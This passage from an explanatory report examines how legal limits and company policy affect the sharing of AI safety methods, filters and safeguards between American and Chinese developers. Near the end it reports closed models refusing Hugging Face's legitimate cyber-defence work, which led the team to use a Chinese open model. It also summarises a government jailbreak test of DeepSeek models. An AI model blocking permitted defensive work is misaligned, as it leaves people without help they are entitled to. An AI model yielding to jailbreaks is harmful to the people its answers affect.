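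Competition law does seem to have made companies more cautious. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share signs of Chinese distillation, but that doubts about the law had limited what they told each other. The two agencies had withdrawn their general guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, which probably added to those doubts. The distillation case is the clearest known example of the law limiting what companies share, but it concerns protecting their models from being copied. There is no comparable public example of a company withholding a warning about a pathogen or a cyberattack for fear of a lawsuit.

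American export rules generally do not cover information and software that a company has made public, but the company may need a license to explain controlled technology privately to a Chinese engineer. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled exports of the most advanced closed AI models and exempted open ones. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

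An American company can therefore post a filter online much more easily than it can help a Chinese company install it. The Atomic Energy Act had much the same effect on nuclear locks during the Cold War. The rules have not stopped open releases, but it is hard to judge whether they have prevented private transfers, because no American developer is publicly known to have asked for permission to give a Chinese developer a safeguard.

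Company policy may be the tighter limit. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred companies with majority owners in China from using its models, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese developer would therefore need an exception from Anthropic to test Claude as OpenAI did. Americans can test open Chinese models without anyone's permission, and Anthropic included Kimi K2, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, in its October 2025 release of Petri, a free testing tool.

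### Whether Chinese developers have used any of it

The best evidence of adoption comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the company used the "constitutional AI approach," which Anthropic published in 2022. In Anthropic's version, a model criticizes and ranks answers according to written principles and then learns from those judgments, so the developer needs fewer human ratings. DeepSeek had its own model vote on answers and used the votes as feedback.

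This is better evidence than anyone has for the Soviet locks, because DeepSeek named its source. But the main benefit DeepSeek reported was better performance on open-ended questions, not fewer dangerous answers. Anthropic had published a method for making models harmless as well as helpful, and a competitor used it to make a model more useful. People who want to withhold training methods could fairly cite this case.

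Alibaba's case is more ambiguous. In September 2025 its Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a family of filters that do the same job as Llama Guard and add a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. The team had plainly studied the American work, since it compared its filters with Meta's and Google's and scored them partly on tests written by American researchers. But it built the filters on its own model, and Alibaba would have needed filters anyway because Chinese rules already required public AI services to control their models' output. The shared tests may have been more useful than the shared filters, since they let the team see where its own filters fell short.

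Chinese developers have published safeguards too. In a 2025 article in *Nature* on its R1 model, DeepSeek described the system that screens conversations on its own service and included the instructions for the model that reviews them. DeepSeek also recommended that others who run R1 add similar controls. American companies could use this material as freely as Chinese companies can use Llama Guard.

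Publishing methods for training models to refuse harmful requests has not made all models equally protected. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The center ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models, so the results don't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's own service, and an American agency had an interest in finding fault. The figures are also more than a year old. Still, the choice of test alone can't explain so large a gap, which suggests that DeepSeek either had not used the published methods or had not used them well.

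A developer may also have a commercial reason to leave out a strict safeguard. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open model from China instead.
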